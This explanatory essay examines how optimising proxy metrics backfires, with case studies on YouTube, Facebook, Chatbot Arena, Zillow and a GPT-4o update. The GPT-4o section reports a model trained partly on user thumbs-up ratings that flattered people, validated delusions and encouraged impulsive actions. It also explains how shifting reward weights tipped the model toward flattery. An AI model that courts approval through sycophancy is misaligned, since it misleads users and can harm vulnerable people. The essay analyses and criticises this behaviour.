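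Watch time also failed to capture whether viewers valued what they watched. Goodrow admits he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts what they would have said. YouTube checks these predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. This tests the model well for people who answer surveys, but it can't show whether everyone else would have answered differently. When Fortune (2019) asked about new internal measures, YouTube declined to discuss them and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

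None of these targets measures accuracy. Goodrow concedes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube deals with this separately. Trained evaluators judge how reliable videos are, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. The recommender demotes what YouTube calls borderline content, which includes misinformation.

Goodrow reports that after YouTube began demoting tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% higher over two and a half months than without the limits. This suggests that the recommender had been promoting videos that reduced viewing in the longer run, but the effect is very small and YouTube gave no margin of error. Goodrow also reports that demoting borderline content, which YouTube began in 2019, cut the time Americans spent watching it through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%. That figure depends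 on YouTube's own model for classifying videos. If the model misses a misleading video, YouTube neither demotes the video nor counts time spent watching it as borderline viewing.

Goodrow also argues that borderline content isn't especially engaging, since flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. The average is the wrong measure, because a recommender shows people the most successful videos of each kind. A better test would be to compare recommendations for randomly chosen viewers with and without the demotions, and have outside fact-checkers rate both sets.

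### Facebook: points for comments and reactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe Facebook's proxy in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned a post one point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" five, and a substantial comment thirty, whether it was friendly or hostile. The software then adjusted these points according to how close the people involved were. Before that adjustment, a post with 200 likes and no comments earned 200 points, while one with 20 likes and ten long, angry comments earned 320.

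Facebook's researchers warned that the change had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. European political parties told the company that they had responded by attacking their opponents more. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. This is a cobra effect, because Facebook's reward changed what the parties tried to achieve. The estimate comes from people with a reason to blame Facebook, and parties may also have become more negative for other reasons.

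Better evidence comes from Facebook's change to a single weight. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that the company's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. So at least part of the proxy had increased the spread of misinformation without increasing activity. Journalists reported the finding without the data that would show how large the effect was.

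Facebook replied that political divisions were much older than its ranking change and that the reporting had misrepresented its work. The reply is reasonable on polarisation, and the later field experiments on feeds support it to some extent, but it doesn't address the finding about misinformation. It also doesn't explain why, according to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one proposed remedy beyond political and health content if it substantially reduced interactions. That decision suggests that the company valued interactions for more than what they indicated about users' wellbeing.

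### GPT-4o: ratings from users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

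OpenAI trains models such as GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for example for correct, safe and well-liked replies. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

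A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply scores higher overall when ratings make up a quarter of the total (0.725 to 0.675), but the flattering one does when they make up half (0.75 to 0.65). The switch to the flattering reply happens once ratings make up more than a third of the total, though neither reward has become less accurate.

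This would be causal Goodhart, as in the laboratory experiments on user feedback, because flattery wins users' approval without helping them. The cause is less certain in OpenAI's case because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the reward based on user ratings to isolate that reward's effect, and neither of the company's two post-mortems reports such a comparison.

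Before the launch, results from OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of usefulness, a test that counted approval would have recorded an improvement.

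Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a harsher account of the episode in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

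They suggest different remedies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post-mortem, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But if HH won on return visits, a measure that already extends beyond a single reply, a longer horizon may not help, because flattery can bring people back. In the simulations of recommenders, optimising over a longer horizon made the problem worse.

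The Decoder reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, because it was in use for only a few days and the version that replaced it was also sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so some crises would have coincided with its use regardless of its output. Estimating how many it caused would require comparing its users with similar people who used a less agreeable chatbot or none.

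OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers and an opt-in early trial for users. When training GPT-5, its next main model, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

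The A/B result is the strongest quantitative evidence in this case because the two models were in use at the same time. Its weakness, as in the mock trials, is that the same scorer may have produced both the reward and the measurement. The standard GPT-5 model also made factual errors in a 26% smaller share of its claims than GPT-4o did, but the two models differ in so many ways that we can infer little from this about the effect of removing flattery.

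OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is good evidence that the update missed the company's own goal. The commercial pressure remained. The Decoder reports that users missed GPT-4o's friendliness and that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025, when it also wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In the same month, OpenAI changed the default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, by the company's own measurements, this reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. A company can pursue both growth and better responses to distress, but if it measures success by daily users, it has to keep checking that the growth doesn't come from flattery.

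### Chatbot leaderboards: votes between replies

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, lets visitors send a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. LMArena turns the votes into a public ranking. Developers want their chatbots to top this ranking, which visitors use to find out which chatbot is better.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high by luck alone. This is regressional Goodhart, the same effect as picking the best of many backtests.

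LMArena replied that it had made its policy on private testing public a year earlier, and that it was not unfair if some companies chose to submit more versions than others. A developer that releases the version people prefer may also give them a better product. If the leaderboard collects new votes on that version after release, the part of its score that came from luck will disappear.

In the best-known failure, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena in April 2025, and it reached second place. When LMArena later tested the version that Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. The votes for the experimental version may have been a fair record of what visitors liked, but they were for a different model from the one people could download, so fresh votes for that version would not have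 corrected the problem.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of one model on different amounts of Arena data. The model's win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the largest share. Because the copies had the same starting point, this is firmer evidence than any before-and-after report. Training on Arena data helped the model with the Arena's kind of question, but the test doesn't show whether its replies became more accurate, because another language model judged them by preference.

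### Zillow Offers: the houses whose owners accept

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began using software to make offers on homes, which it would repair and resell. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. By then it expected to lose up to $569 million, or about $30,000 a home, on homes it had bought or agreed to buy, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

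The Zestimate was fairly accurate, with a median error of 2% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes that were not for sale, according to the article. But a company that offers what it thinks homes are worth tends to buy the ones it overvalues. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values five at $330,000 and five at $270,000. Its estimates are right on average. If the company offers the model's estimate for each house and the owners know what their houses are worth, only the five overvalued houses will sell, and the company will lose $30,000 on each.

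Real owners may accept a little less for a quick sale. The next example assumes that owners know their home's value and accept any offer above 95% of it. It also assumes that the model's errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, so a median error of 6.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%. The table leaves out fees, repairs and changes in the market.

| Offer compared with the model's estimate | Owners who accept | Average price paid, compared with true value |
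|---|---|---|
| 16% lower | 13% | About equal |
| 5% lower | 50% | 3% too high |
| The same | 69% | 5% too high |
| 5% higher | 84% | 8% too high |

The company breaks even only if it bids so low that about one owner in eight accepts. Zillow's experience in early 2021 fits this. Its models were underestimating how fast prices were rising, so its offers were low. According to press reports relayed by the blogger Donnelly, only about 10% of the owners who asked for an offer accepted it, and the business did better than Zillow had expected.

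The competing explanation for Zillow's losses is that managers deliberately raised its offers in order to buy more homes. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, had set a target of 5,000 a month, and rivals such as Opendoor were ahead. Bloomberg Businessweek, citing a person familiar with the decision, reported that Zillow "turned up the dials" in the second quarter of 2021. Inman (2021) quotes an employee in southern California who said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50–60%. The finance chief, Allen Parker, acknowledged a decision to buy faster on a call with analysts, according to The Real Deal (2021). In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

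Investors who sued Zillow make the most specific claims. They allege that a programme called Project Ketchup added "overlays" that raised the prices set by the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) gives the alleged average increase as 4–8%, and the court's 2024 order in the same case mentions increases of up to 7%. The court was summarising these allegations, not making findings. The investors also say that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work, so unsold homes piled up.

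Zillow (2021) gave a third explanation in its announcement, blaming "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". A model can value a house correctly today and still be wrong about its price several months later, when the company has repaired it and found a buyer. The median time this took grew from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October.

Each explanation corresponds to a different mechanism. If owners accepted mainly the offers that were too high by mistake, the failure was regressional, and the owners' knowledge of their own homes made it worse. If managers raised offers to buy more homes, the failure was causal, because paying more increases purchases without making any of them more profitable. If the forecasts relied on a pace of price growth that didn't last, the failure was extremal.

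The size of the losses doesn't settle the question. Shortly before closing the business, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. A loss of $30,000 per home is 7–8% of that price, close to the alleged overlays. But the table shows that selection alone could explain much of the loss, and a modest forecast error could explain the rest.

Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America's analysts had found other signs of overpayment. The prices Zillow paid in Austin implied that the homes had gained an average of 27% a year since their previous sales, whereas homes in the city had gained about 6% a year over five years. The analysts suspected that Zillow was buying speculative houses. However, the comparison exaggerates the overpayment by an unknown amount, because some of the homes may have been renovated since their last sale and Austin's prices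 had risen unusually fast during the pandemic.

The timing of Zillow's losses favours the explanation that managers' decisions contributed to them. Owners had always been able to turn down low offers, and forecasts had been wrong before, yet results were better than expected in early 2021. Zillow's $304 million write-down for the third quarter was on homes it bought that quarter, after raising its offers. Redfin, a rival in the same market, had started making more cautious offers in March. The explanations still overlap, because a company that adds a fixed percentage to every offer also adds it where its estimate was already too high, and the owners of those homes are the most likely to accept.

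Comparing resale results for similar homes bought in the same weeks with and without an overlay would show how much the overlays cost. Rivals' results are a weaker comparison because each company bought different houses. The court has certified the investors' suit as a class action, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. The case is about what Zillow told its shareholders, but to decide whether statements about the algorithm were misleading, a jury will probably need to hear how the company actually set its prices.
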